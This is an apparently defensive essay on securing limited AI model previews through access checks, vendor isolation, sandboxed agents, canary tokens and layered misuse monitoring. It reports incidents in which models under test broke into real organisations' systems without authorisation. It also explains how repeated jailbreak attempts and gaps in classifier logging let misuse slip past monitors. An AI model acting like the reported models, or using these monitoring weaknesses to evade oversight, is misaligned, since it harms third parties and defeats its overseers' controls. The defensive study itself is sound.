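
Anthropic's list of models on Foundry includes claude-mythos-5, claude-mythos-5-1 and claude-mythos-5-2. Someone guessing the next model's name would try claude-mythos-5-3, claude-mythos-5-5 and claude-mythos-6, and would probably find it within ten tries. A wider search of ten product names, twenty version numbers and five endings such as "preview" has 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 candidates. At one request a second, a program could try them all in about 17 minutes.

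A random 128-bit name is a string of 128 ones and zeros, usually written as 32 digits and letters. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible names. An attacker who could send a billion guesses a second would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ guesses a year. On average, the attacker would have to try half the names, which would take

(1.7 × 10³⁸) ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ years.

That is hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. A random UUID, a common type of identifier, has only 122 random bits because the format fixes the other six. That makes the search 64 times shorter, but still far too long to be practical.

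A secret model name can't replace a permission check. The name appears in every partner's code, and often in logs, error reports and screenshots. If it leaks, the developer has to change it for everyone, while a leaked key affects only one partner. IETF's *RFC 9562* (2024), the internet standard for UUIDs, forbids using them as "identifiers whose mere possession grants access". Amazon and Microsoft published Mythos Preview's name in their documentation, which is harmless as long as the server checks whether each account may use the model.

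A server's refusals can also reveal names. A web server returns the code 403 when it refuses a request and 404 when it finds nothing at the address. If a request for a restricted model returns 403 and a request for a nonexistent one returns 404, an outsider can try the thousand candidates and learn which unreleased models exist. The server should therefore give the same response whether the model doesn't exist or the user isn't permitted to access it.

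Sending a 404 error to hide that something exists is an established practice. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, describes it, and GitHub does it for private code repositories. OpenAI's API appears to do it for models. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes a 404 error that doesn't distinguish between a missing model and one the user can't access. On Google's platform, Carlos_Rossi_Souto, in *Request allowlist access for claude-opus-5 (Vertex AI)*, reported a 404 for a Claude model that the user's project could not yet use.

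Response time, like the error code and wording, can reveal whether a model exists. If the server takes longer to refuse a request for a real model than for an imaginary one, an attacker can measure the difference. To avoid this, the server can check only the list of models that the account may use. If the name isn't there, it refuses without checking whether the model exists, so both kinds of request go through the same steps. When a user asks which models are available, the server should answer from that list too.

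Identical refusals make honest mistakes harder to diagnose. A partner who mistyped the name gets the same message as one whose permission has expired. The provider can determine the real reason after sending the refusal and record it for its support staff. Microsoft instead documents separate errors on Foundry for missing permissions and for a wrong address or deployment name. Separate errors are more convenient for users and reveal little about models whose names are already public, but they would be a poor choice for an unannounced model.

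### Vendors and cloud resellers

Public reports do not establish whether Mythos Preview shared infrastructure with production. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor environment, according to The Next Web, but that fits either arrangement. Separation alone would not have closed off access through the vendor, because anyone who obtains a vendor's working key to a separate environment can get in.

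The developer can treat each vendor as an outsider and give it an entry point that offers only the models in its current assignment. It can also keep the real keys off the vendor's platform by having the platform send requests through a gateway that the developer runs, which adds the key. Someone who exploits a flaw in the platform might still send requests through the gateway, but could reach only the assigned models and could not steal the key. Neither measure helps when a vendor's job is to test the restricted model, so the developer then has to rely on device checks, short assignments and monitoring.

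Cloud resellers present a different problem because the developer may not run the servers. Microsoft described access on Foundry as solely at Anthropic's discretion. On Bedrock, AWS account teams contacted the organisations on the allow-list. In *Claude Mythos Preview*, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced a private preview for a select group of Google Cloud customers.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon keeps one deployment account for each model developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it. The developer has no access to that account, so it can't see the logs, prompts or answers. On Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, the Mythos models now listed run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. In April, a Microsoft customer described the same difference for Claude models in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026) and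 grouped Google's platform with Amazon's.

If Mythos Preview followed the usual pattern, Anthropic, Amazon and Google each ran systems that held its weights. At Amazon, it would also have shared a deployment account with Anthropic's ordinary models, unless AWS made an exception.

Amazon's security boundary protects customers, since an intruder at Anthropic can't read a bank's prompts on Bedrock, but it also stops Anthropic from looking for misuse there. The rules have changed since the first preview. In June, AWS told customers that data they agreed to retain would leave its security boundary. Under a later rule, AWS does any required human review itself and doesn't share the content with model developers.

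Withdrawing a model is also harder when another company serves it. Google, for example, sets the retirement dates for Claude models on its platform, and they can differ from Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Vertex AI*. Those dates are for planned retirement. A developer may also have to take a model offline within hours, as Anthropic did in June, so it should agree on an emergency procedure with each reseller before launch. If it can't get acceptable terms, it can run the model itself and leave login and billing to the reseller, as Anthropic does with Microsoft for Mythos on Foundry.

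### Agents with internet access

An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, for example by running commands or opening web pages. If its environment has outbound internet access, the agent can connect to other people's computers without a person approving each step. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported several incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached real systems without authorisation.

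Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. On 31 August it described several changes to its systems, most of which it had begun before the July incidents. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It has also tightened the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which its workloads run. After the incidents, it moved high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes.

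When a network blocks connections by default, a program can connect only to destinations that an administrator has approved. If the administrator forgets one that the program needs, the task fails and somebody notices. If the network allows everything except a list of forbidden destinations, a forgotten entry leaves a gap that may go unnoticed until an agent uses it.

Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt similar rules. By default, their cyber evaluations should run in a sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't read them or pass them on. Testers should check this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside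 a second sandbox.

Those rules are for evaluations. Partners who use Mythos 5 for defensive work also run it without cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still preparing separate practices for them. Their work is harder to isolate because an agent that repairs a browser, for example, may need to download software libraries and test its changes, which it can't do in a completely sealed environment. The partner can keep internal copies of the libraries, or send outbound requests through a proxy, a server that forwards them only to approved sites. Internal copies are safer, because an agent could send private data out through an approved site that accepts uploads, such as a code-hosting service.

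The developer can enforce outbound limits only on machines it controls. If a partner runs the agent on its own computers, the developer's servers only exchange text with the agent. Its other connections start from the partner's network, so sealing the preview environment doesn't restrict them. The developer therefore has to either put outbound limits into its agreement with the partner and ask for evidence that they work, or provide a hosted sandbox for the agent.

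### Objections to a separate environment

A second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target. If each copy has a 1% chance of theft in a year and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. A separate environment would have to roughly halve the risk to each copy to keep the total at 1%. However, production doesn't need a copy while only preview partners can use the model. The developer can keep the weights out of production until general release, so that the preview environment holds the only serving copy.

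That reply doesn't work for Mythos 5.2, because production needs the same weights for Fable 5.2 anyway. Separate keys and networks can still keep outsiders away from the version with fewer safeguards, but a second copy of the weights adds risk for little benefit. The developer would do better to share the weight storage and separate the rest.

Reserved hardware also stands idle. Suppose partners need forty servers at the busiest hour but only twelve on average. An average of 70% of the capacity is then idle, and each answer costs about 3.3 times what it would if the machines were always busy. The extra cost compared with production is smaller, because production machines have quiet hours too. The developer can reduce it further by running large code scans at night or limiting how much each partner can use at once. It could also lend idle machines to production and wipe them before taking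 them back, although this weakens the separation. When computing capacity is scarce, I would expect much of the shortage to fall on ordinary customers, as slower service or lower limits.

A developer also learns less about how a model will behave in production if the preview differs from it. GitLab, which hosts software projects, tests new versions of its own software in a canary stage that is only partly separate from production. According to GitLab's *Environments Canary Stage*, the new version runs on some separate servers but shares its database and file storage with the main stage. Users have the same credentials and permissions in both, and about 5% of ordinary traffic goes to the canary stage automatically. GitLab can therefore see how new code handles real users and live data, but the stages can affect each other. For example, switching on a feature in one stage also switches it on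 in the other, because the setting is in the shared database.

That design suits a company that plans to release the new version to everyone soon. It would be a bad way to restrict a dangerous model, since ordinary users reach the canary stage by default. But the objection is partly right, because a company can't learn how a service will cope with millions of users from a few dozen partners on lightly loaded machines.

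Preview customers can show how well the model does real work. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, early customers tried Claude Opus 4.6 on their own problems, and on its first attempt it diagnosed a bug that the previous model had failed to diagnose at least five times. They could have learned this on a separate network too. If the developer later decides on a general release, it can test the load with a short canary release in production. Running the same serving software in both environments makes the results easier to compare, because a new fault is then more likely to come from the extra traffic than from a difference in versions.

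## Placing canary tokens and reading their alarms

An intruder who enters a preview environment with a working key looks like an ordinary partner. A canary token can expose the intruder without anyone having to judge whether a request looks suspicious, because legitimate users have no reason to touch it.

Suppose the developer plants an API key in a configuration file. The key grants no access, but the developer has a program, the listener, that recognises it. When someone tries the key, the server refuses the request as it would with any invalid key, and the listener records the attempt. The listener then sends the security staff an alarm with the time, the network address the request came from and an identifier for the token. The developer keeps a private list of where it put each token, so staff can look up which file the person had read.

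The place where a token was planted is often more useful than the network address it was used from, which may belong to a rented server on another continent. If a key existed only in one vendor's repository, whoever used it had seen that repository or a copy of it.

### Honeytokens and honeywords

Lance Spitzner, who worked on honeypots (decoy computers set up for attackers to break into), extended the idea to files and records in an article published by Symantec (2003). He credited the word "honeytoken" to Augusto Paes de Barros, who had used it on a mailing list that year. Spitzner also gave older examples of the practice. He had read of mapmakers adding bogus towns to catch competitors who copied their maps, and he cited Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg*, in which Stoll tracks a German hacker with planted files. The files included a postal address for requesting more documents, and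 someone on the hacker's side wrote to it.

Spitzner's main example was a hospital where hundreds of employees may open patient records and it is complicated to track who may see which ones. The hospital adds a record for a "John F. Kennedy" who is not a patient, and an employee who opens it is probably browsing. Approved users of a limited-release model pose a similar problem, since they also have valid permissions. Spitzner expected honeytokens to be most useful against insiders, but he warned that an alarm might only mean an employee was confused.

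*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied decoys to passwords. Companies store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover them by scrambling likely guesses and comparing the results. Juels and Rivest proposed storing each user's real password among 19 false ones and raising an alarm when someone logs in with a false one. If the false passwords are as plausible as the real one, a thief who recovers all twenty and tries one has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

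Juels and Rivest thought that even a 25% chance of an alarm on each account might be enough to reveal large-scale use of a stolen file. If those chances are independent, a thief who tries ten accounts sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

In their design, the login server has no record of which of the twenty passwords is real. A second, better protected machine, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real one and raises the alarm. A thief who steals the login server's file therefore can't use it to pick out the decoys. If the honeychecker's list leaks as well, users are no worse off than with ordinary passwords. The builder of a preview environment can copy this arrangement by keeping the list of decoys off the preview servers. The front server would pass each key it doesn't recognise to a separate listener, which checks whether that key is a decoy.

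### Decoys for a model preview

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly described using canary tokens in a model preview. The closest mention is in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which includes "deception technology such as honeypots" among the company's monitoring measures for protecting model weights. It doesn't describe the decoys or their placement. Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent security. Its examples of such security include audit logging and penetration testing, but not decoys. A builder therefore has to adapt methods from other kinds of systems.

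**Decoy model names.** The developer can add names to its front server that look real but lead to no model. A request for one gets the same refusal as a request for any other unavailable model, but it sets off an alarm. The alarm can reveal an outsider guessing with someone else's credential, as the Mythos Preview group apparently did, or a thief who has stolen a partner's key and is looking for other models to use it on.

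Innocent users also guess model names. An engineer who uses claude-mythos-5-2 might try claude-mythos-5-3 to see whether it is out yet, so one such request shouldn't page anyone at night. A less obvious name that appears only in a planted file gives a much stronger signal, because the person must have read the file to know it, but it won't catch someone who is only guessing. A developer could use both kinds of name and treat only requests for the planted one as urgent.

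**Decoy API keys in vendor repositories.** Programmers often leave working keys in code repositories or in build and test systems, and intruders look for them there. A decoy key can expose an outsider in a vendor's systems or someone stealing keys from a partner's systems. Decoys suit vendors particularly well because the developer doesn't run their networks. An attempt to use the key reaches the developer's own server, so the vendor only has to agree to the planting, not install anything.

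If the platform flaw that Anthropic described in August had exposed a few decoy keys, the contractors who exploited it might have tried a decoy first, and Anthropic could have learned of the problem well before the outside tip. But if the flaw exposed only one key, decoys elsewhere on the platform would not have helped.

Decoy keys near the model storage can also reveal someone trying to steal the weights. NVIDIA has proposed putting canary tokens inside saved model files. It suggests using Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded, so that a stolen copy can send a signal when the thief opens it. The same feature makes Pickle files dangerous to open, and safer formats exist. A company that uses a safer format could still keep a worthless Pickle file beside the real weights as a decoy.

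**Decoy documents in partner portals.** The developer can plant a decoy document in the portal where partners read instructions and report problems, and have the portal raise an alarm when someone opens it. A decoy on the front page may cause false alarms, because a conscientious engineer may open everything there. A fictitious partner's folder is a better place. Anyone who opens the decoy there is looking at what appears to be another company's material, and could be an approved user who has strayed or an outsider using someone else's login.

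Spitzner also suggested putting a decoy login inside a decoy email. A person may open a message by accident, but using the password in it takes a second, deliberate step. A decoy key in a portal document works the same way and gives staff better reason to take an alarm seriously.

These decoys do little against an approved user who misuses the model without looking around, because that person touches nothing that the developer planted.

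**A different marker for each partner.** Spitzner proposed planting a different login in each executive's email, so that an attempt to use one would show whose mail the intruder had read. For a preview, the developer can give every partner the same setup guide with a different decoy key in it. If someone uses one of these keys, the leak began with the copy that contained it. After a theft or an unauthorised login, this could narrow the search from fifty companies to one, but it doesn't show whether an employee passed the guide on, a supplier lost it or an attacker took it from a laptop.

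Canary tokens are weakest against distillation because the accounts involved are allowed to use the model and receive its answers. Like the mapmakers, a developer could put a different false fact into each partner's answers, then look for those facts in competitors' models. But honest partners would receive the false facts too, which is unacceptable in a tool that people use to repair hospital software.

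### The odds of touching a decoy

Suppose the developer has one real model name and *d* decoys, and a guesser finds them all equally plausible. The guesser is equally likely to reach any of the *d* + 1 names first, so the chance of reaching a decoy before the real name is

*d* / (*d* + 1).

With nine decoys, the chance is 90%. Guesses that match nothing don't change it, because they affect neither the real name nor the decoys. Juels and Rivest used the same formula for passwords, with their twenty passwords corresponding to one real name and nineteen decoys. Nineteen decoys raise the chance only to 95%, so a developer soon gains more from making the decoys plausible than from adding more of them.

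If half of all guessers try the real name first because it is the obvious choice, decoys can catch at most the other half in time, no matter how many there are. Anthropic announced the name Mythos Preview on the day the outsiders got in, so a decoy named after some other product would probably not have tempted them. Decoys would have needed the same product name with different endings or dates, in the format that had leaked from Mercor.

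Keys work slightly differently because a thief may find several at once and try more than one. Suppose a repository contains ten keys, three of them decoys, and a thief picks two at random. The first is real with probability 7/10. If it is, six of the remaining nine are real, so the second is real with probability 6/9. The chance of setting off an alarm is therefore

1 − (7 × 6) / (10 × 9) ≈ 53%.

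A thief who tries five of the ten keys sets off an alarm about 92% of the time. Planting three more decoys would raise the chance of an alarm when a thief tries two keys from 53% to 73%. Removing unneeded real keys works better and also leaves less to steal. With two real keys and the original three decoys, the chance that a thief who tries two keys sets off an alarm is 1 − (2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 90%.

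All of this assumes that the intruder has to guess. An intruder who already knows the right name, or a thief who knows which key works, will not touch a decoy, however many there are. If half of all intruders know the right name, nine decoy names catch only about 45% of the total.

The Mythos Preview group was somewhere in between, because it had a contractor's access but reportedly had to guess where the model was. Good decoys would have had a reasonable chance of catching that guess, but no chance of catching a contractor who was assigned to test Mythos Preview and passed the details to friends.

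### A planted key at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) is one of the more detailed published accounts of canary tokens exposing a real attacker. The company, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had thousands of tokens in its code and infrastructure, and one of them set off an alarm on Saturday 26 April 2025. The attacker had exploited a mistake in an automated task on the code-hosting site GitHub. The task ran code that the attacker had submitted from a copy of a Grafana repository, and this code extracted the credentials available to the task. The attacker then deleted the copy to hide the attack and used a stolen credential to repeat it on four private repositories.

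Some of the stolen credentials were decoys. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that the company had planted keys for Amazon's cloud among the secrets in its GitHub account. The attacker ran a program to check which of the stolen keys worked, and it tried a planted one. Thinkst, which supplied the tokens, was watching the Amazon accounts behind them, and its system immediately alerted Grafana's staff.

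Grafana had placed some tokens where every repository could use them, to reveal a break-in anywhere, and others in individual repositories, to show where it had happened. This placement let the staff find the exact entry point, even though the attacker had tried to remove the traces. The company says it contained the intrusion within minutes, and its investigation found no changes to its code and no access to customer data or production systems.

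A second post, also titled *Grafana security update* (2025), partly credits the quick response to engineers in several time zones, some of whom were awake when the weekend alarm arrived. The early warning probably mattered, because the attacker seemed to be collecting credentials for later use. Grafana cited the security firm Mandiant's finding that attackers wait an average of 11 days before exploiting a stolen credential. However, this is Grafana's account of its own success, and nobody knows how soon its other monitoring would have found the attacker.

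The same company had a worse incident a year later. On 11 May 2026, malicious code from a compromised software package leaked credentials from its build machines. Grafana detected this and replaced many credentials that day but missed one, according to a notice from Grafana Labs (2026). An attacker used that credential to copy the company's repositories. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) puts the start of the copying at 13:28 on 14 May. The security team learned of a ransom demand 43 hours later, at 08:30 on 16 May.

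By the previous summer, Grafana had deployed tens of thousands of canary tokens. Its review of the 2026 incident doesn't mention them, so it is unclear whether the attacker touched any or whether staff missed an alarm. But the case is consistent with the arithmetic for an intruder who already has a working key and can do a great deal of damage without trying another.

### Professional attackers among decoys

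The Tularosa experiment tested decoys on a larger scale, though it used decoy computers rather than planted keys. Its participants were professional red-teamers, who break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes how the experiment varied both whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were told that it might contain deception.

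In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed results for 123 participants. Each spent a day attacking a private copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every attempt to break in.

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. In these groups, 52% of the commands that contained a specific machine's address were aimed at a decoy, and 35% of the network traffic went to decoys. Participants with neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits, compared with 2.3 for those with decoys but no warning and 1.9 for those with both.

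The first result is weaker than it sounds, because half the machines were decoys and a single packet sent to one counted as a touch. Someone who chose five machines at random would have had only about a 3% chance of missing every decoy, and a scan of the whole network would have reached all of them. Making half the network fake was therefore almost enough by itself to catch everybody. The fall in successful exploits is better evidence, because it shows that the decoys also took up skilled people's time and effort.

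The decoys were still useful when participants had been warned. Warned participants set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with about 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many of them went looking for the deception. The warned group also set off more alarms in total, but only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group. Only one participant in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

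The experiment used a simulated network, allowed one day for work that often takes a week or more, and had no penalty for getting caught, so a real attacker would probably be more careful. But the decoys were very simple, and more convincing ones might work better. A smaller body of evidence supports the experiment's findings. *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues) found that deception on individual computers stopped participants from completing a data-theft task.

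For a model preview, these results apply best to an intruder moving through a developer's or vendor's network, perhaps in search of weights, because that person has to explore and can easily run into a decoy. Someone who sends prompts with a stolen key sees only one address and never encounters the 50 fake machines.

### False alarms and neglected tokens

A few Grafana Labs employees set off canary tokens while looking around, before the company had formally announced the tokens to staff. The company could ask them why they had opened those credentials and then dismiss the alarms. A model developer can also question its own staff, but questioning a partner's engineer it has never met is more awkward.

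Telling people about the tokens reduces accidental alarms, but it can also warn an insider. Grafana recommends listing common token names and locations in an internal wiki. That seems to reveal too much for a preview, since an intruder might also read the wiki. The decoys in the Tularosa study still worked after a vague warning, which suggests a compromise. A developer could tell partners that decoys exist and give the locations only to one security contact at each company.

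Automated scanners also cause false alarms. Many programs search public repositories for exposed keys and try them, so Grafana advises using few tokens there. In a cybersecurity preview, the model itself could set off such alarms. Partners use Mythos to search their own code for weaknesses, and it should report any exposed key it finds. An agent might also try the key to see whether it works, which would alert the developer. Decoy keys are therefore better placed where the partner's agents have no reason to search, and the partner's security contact should know about any placed elsewhere.

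With many tokens, even rare accidents can produce too many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gives each of 200 partners 20 tokens, and someone sets off each token by accident once in ten years. The 4,000 tokens would produce 400 false alarms a year, more than one a day. If two real intrusions a year also set off an alarm, about one alarm in 200 would be real, and staff would soon stop expecting alarms to be real. A hundred tokens with the same accident rate would produce ten false alarms a year, few enough to investigate thoroughly. Grafana's experience suggests that more tokens are manageable if accidents are much rarer, but a new programme has no record to rely on and should start small.

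Decoys also need upkeep as the systems around them change. If the developer launches a real model under a name it had used as a decoy, honest customers will set off the alarm as soon as they use it. If a vendor moves its work to a new repository, the tokens in the old one protect very little. After an alarm, staff need to plant a replacement but keep watching the original token, because the attacker may use it again or sell it.

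The listener can fail too. If it stops running or sends its messages to a mailbox that nobody reads, staff see no alarms, just as they would if nobody had triggered a token. Grafana sends alerts to a chat channel and to the phones of on-call security staff, and escalates to their managers if necessary. It also recommends deliberately triggering a few tokens after planting them, to check that the alarm reaches a person. For a preview that runs for months, it makes sense to repeat that test regularly, including once at a weekend.

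## Collecting telemetry and finding misuse across many requests

Canary tokens won't expose an approved user who misuses the model but never goes looking for keys or documents, or a thief who has already stolen a working key. Both leave traces only in the records of ordinary use, so a developer needs detailed telemetry and a way to analyse it to catch them.

### What to record

No developer appears to have published a full list of what it records during a limited preview. General security practice suggests at least these items for every request, including those the server refuses:

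| Record | Why keep it |
|---|---|
| Account | Connects the request to an organisation, a person and an approved purpose |
| Credential | Distinguishes one partner's keys from each other, so staff can cancel only the stolen one |
| Network origin | Reveals requests from outside the partner's usual networks |
| Time | Reveals sudden bursts and unusual hours |
| Model name | Reveals use of a model outside the account's assignment, and guesses at unreleased ones |
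| Token counts | Measure how much text went in and came out |
| Tool calls | Show which commands an agent ran and which sites it contacted |
| Refusals | Many in a row can mean that someone is testing the safeguards |
| Classifier scores | Preserve near misses that were too weak to block |
| Prompts and outputs | Show what the user wanted and what the model provided |

Tokens in this sense are the word fragments that models read and write. They have nothing to do with canary tokens.

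Apart from the prompts and outputs, telemetry takes very little storage. Suppose partners send a million requests a day. At 500 bytes per request, the other records take up half a gigabyte a day. If the average request involves 20,000 tokens of code, or about 80 kilobytes, the prompts and outputs add another 80 gigabytes. A developer can afford to store both, but the prompts and outputs contain partners' source code and unfixed flaws, so partners will want strict limits on how they are stored and used.

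### What the records reveal without the text

The first six items are metadata, which is information about a request other than its content. They can reveal a good deal of misuse before anyone reads a prompt, as they could have with the Mythos Preview group.

A key used from Chicago at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:20 has probably leaked, unless the partner runs programs in both places. If a partner usually generates two million tokens a day and suddenly generates twenty million, it may have started a large project, or someone else may have its key. The developer can often find out which by calling the partner.

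Metadata can also connect accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before use. The operator logged in through the same proxies, or relay servers, as a network of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block this because the research had legitimate uses, but the metadata gave good reason to distrust the account.

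A tester who uses the model to examine a rival's software won't stand out in the metadata if their requests arrive at the usual hours and rate, so a person or a program also has to read the prompts.

### Classifiers on each exchange

The first layer of analysis is a classifier that scores each prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. If either score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate use.

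Anthropic described such a system in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its protections for models that might help novices make weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers were language models that at first covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were close to dangerous ones, and generated artificial examples of each. The borderline examples matter most, because a classifier trained only on obvious cases would probably block many ordinary biology requests.

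Partners in a limited release often need answers that a classifier would block. In 2025, Anthropic could already exempt vetted customers from some classifier actions while continuing to monitor them, and it could restore the blocking if it saw signs of misuse.

An exemption should turn off only blocking, so that the classifier still scores each exchange and the service still records the score. On the vendors' human feedback platforms, one setting had turned off both blocking and recording. The Next Web reported that the only way to find misuse among about 133 million exchanges was then to search the raw transcripts. Separate settings would have helped, as would an alert when the flags stopped, because a classifier that normally flags something every day has probably stopped working if it suddenly flags nothing.

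### Monitoring over hours and weeks

The second layer, cross-request monitoring, looks for patterns that no single exchange contains. A program collects the records from a window of time, such as an hour or a month, and groups them by account, key and organisation. It also groups accounts that share a payment card or a proxy. It compares each group's activity with its history and with the work the partner said it would do. A language model can then read the most suspicious groups' records and pass the worst to a person. A builder needs short windows to catch bursts and long ones to catch slow, steady misuse.

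This kind of monitoring can use larger and slower models than real-time classifiers, because no user is waiting for an answer. But it can't stop an exchange that has already finished, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025.

A dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 shows why the second layer is necessary. A studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users of apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. The fraud was much easier to recognise when thousands of personas could be traced to one operator.

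Reading everything with a large model is expensive, so it makes sense to search in stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from evaluations and training, for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

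An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access. It missed another set with access, which contained one of the four incidents. Later stages can't recover what the first one leaves out, so the first should use little enough compute to run on every transcript and should send anything doubtful to the next stage.

### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

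In 2025, Anthropic was limited in what data it could store for monitoring across requests, and under arrangements with some business customers it stored nothing. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* removed much of this limitation for Mythos-class models by requiring temporary storage of prompts and outputs on every platform. The company's reason was that some attacks, including espionage and data extortion campaigns, are visible only across many requests.

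Anthropic also covers more kinds of misuse now. Fable has safeguards against cyberattacks, and Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for distillation when it launched Fable 5.

The company has also become less confident in classifiers alone. In 2025 it called them central to its protections. In September 2026, after finding state-linked researchers using Claude to study toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, it concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work. It now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, backed by stored data and information about accounts and institutions. I find this convincing, and it seems to apply equally to cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may want the same exploit. But it also means that the partners whose requests are blocked least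 need the closest monitoring.

### What human investigators add

In the third layer, a human investigator decides what an alert means. They can start with the metadata, then read the flagged exchanges and compare them with the partner's approved purpose. If the activity is still unexplained, they can ask the partner's security contact. The investigator should also report the conclusion to whoever maintains the detectors, so that a detector that keeps flagging the same harmless job can be corrected.

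When Anthropic discovered the gap on its human feedback platforms, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

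Knowing who had sent the messages and why therefore eliminated about 95% of the flags before anyone had to read them. A partner's description of its own work can help in the same way. The result is weaker evidence about what the model missed, since The Next Web doesn't mention any check of transcripts the model didn't flag. Reading a few hundred of those at random would reveal little, because real misuse is rare. A better test is to have staff send harmful requests without warning the monitoring team and count how many the team catches.

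### Five hundred attempts at one request

Someone who wants a blocked answer can reword the request and try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts will usually fail at least once against a user who makes 500 of them. A monitor that checks each request separately would find about 497 individually harmless failures and two or three successes, which it might not detect as misuse.

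The burst is easy to see. An honest engineer may be blocked by mistake several times a day but has little reason to reword the same request 500 times. If the system stops the account after 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 9.5%. A classifier that cut the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 0.05% would still leave a 22% chance over 500 attempts. In this example, limiting repetition reduces the risk more than a much better classifier would, as long as the monitor can link accounts that belong to the same person.

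Real attempts aren't independent. Rewordings of one request resemble each other, so a classifier that catches the first may catch nearly all of them, and 92% would be too high. But a person also learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

The damage from one successful jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) depends on the subject. Anthropic argued in 2025 that making a biological weapon would require help over a long period, so it worried mainly about jailbreaks that work reliably. A single answer from a cybersecurity model could do serious harm if it is a working exploit.

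Repeated attempts can also be preparation for a larger campaign. Anthropic found that a company trying to distil Claude had run a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a bigger campaign. Detecting the trial early could have stopped the company from learning which techniques worked.

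A developer can fix its classifiers once it knows which wording got past them. In 2025, Anthropic planned to generate many variations of a successful jailbreak and train the classifier on them within days or weeks, depending on its severity. That may be too slow for a thirteen-day preview, so staff would have to suspend the account first.

### Stolen keys

Thieves can start using a stolen key within minutes. In an experiment described by GBHackers, researchers at Entro Labs published working keys for Amazon's cloud on sites such as GitHub. Strangers began testing them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the earliest. In a real intrusion reported in HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, someone using a stolen login with limited permissions gained full control of a company's Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes. The intruder then spread across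 19 identities in the account and used the company's access to AI models.

A monitor that runs once a day would detect such a theft about twelve hours late on average. At one request a second, the thief could send about 43,000 requests in that time. An hourly check would reduce that to about 1,800. Simple metadata checks, such as checking whether a network address is new, can run on every request.

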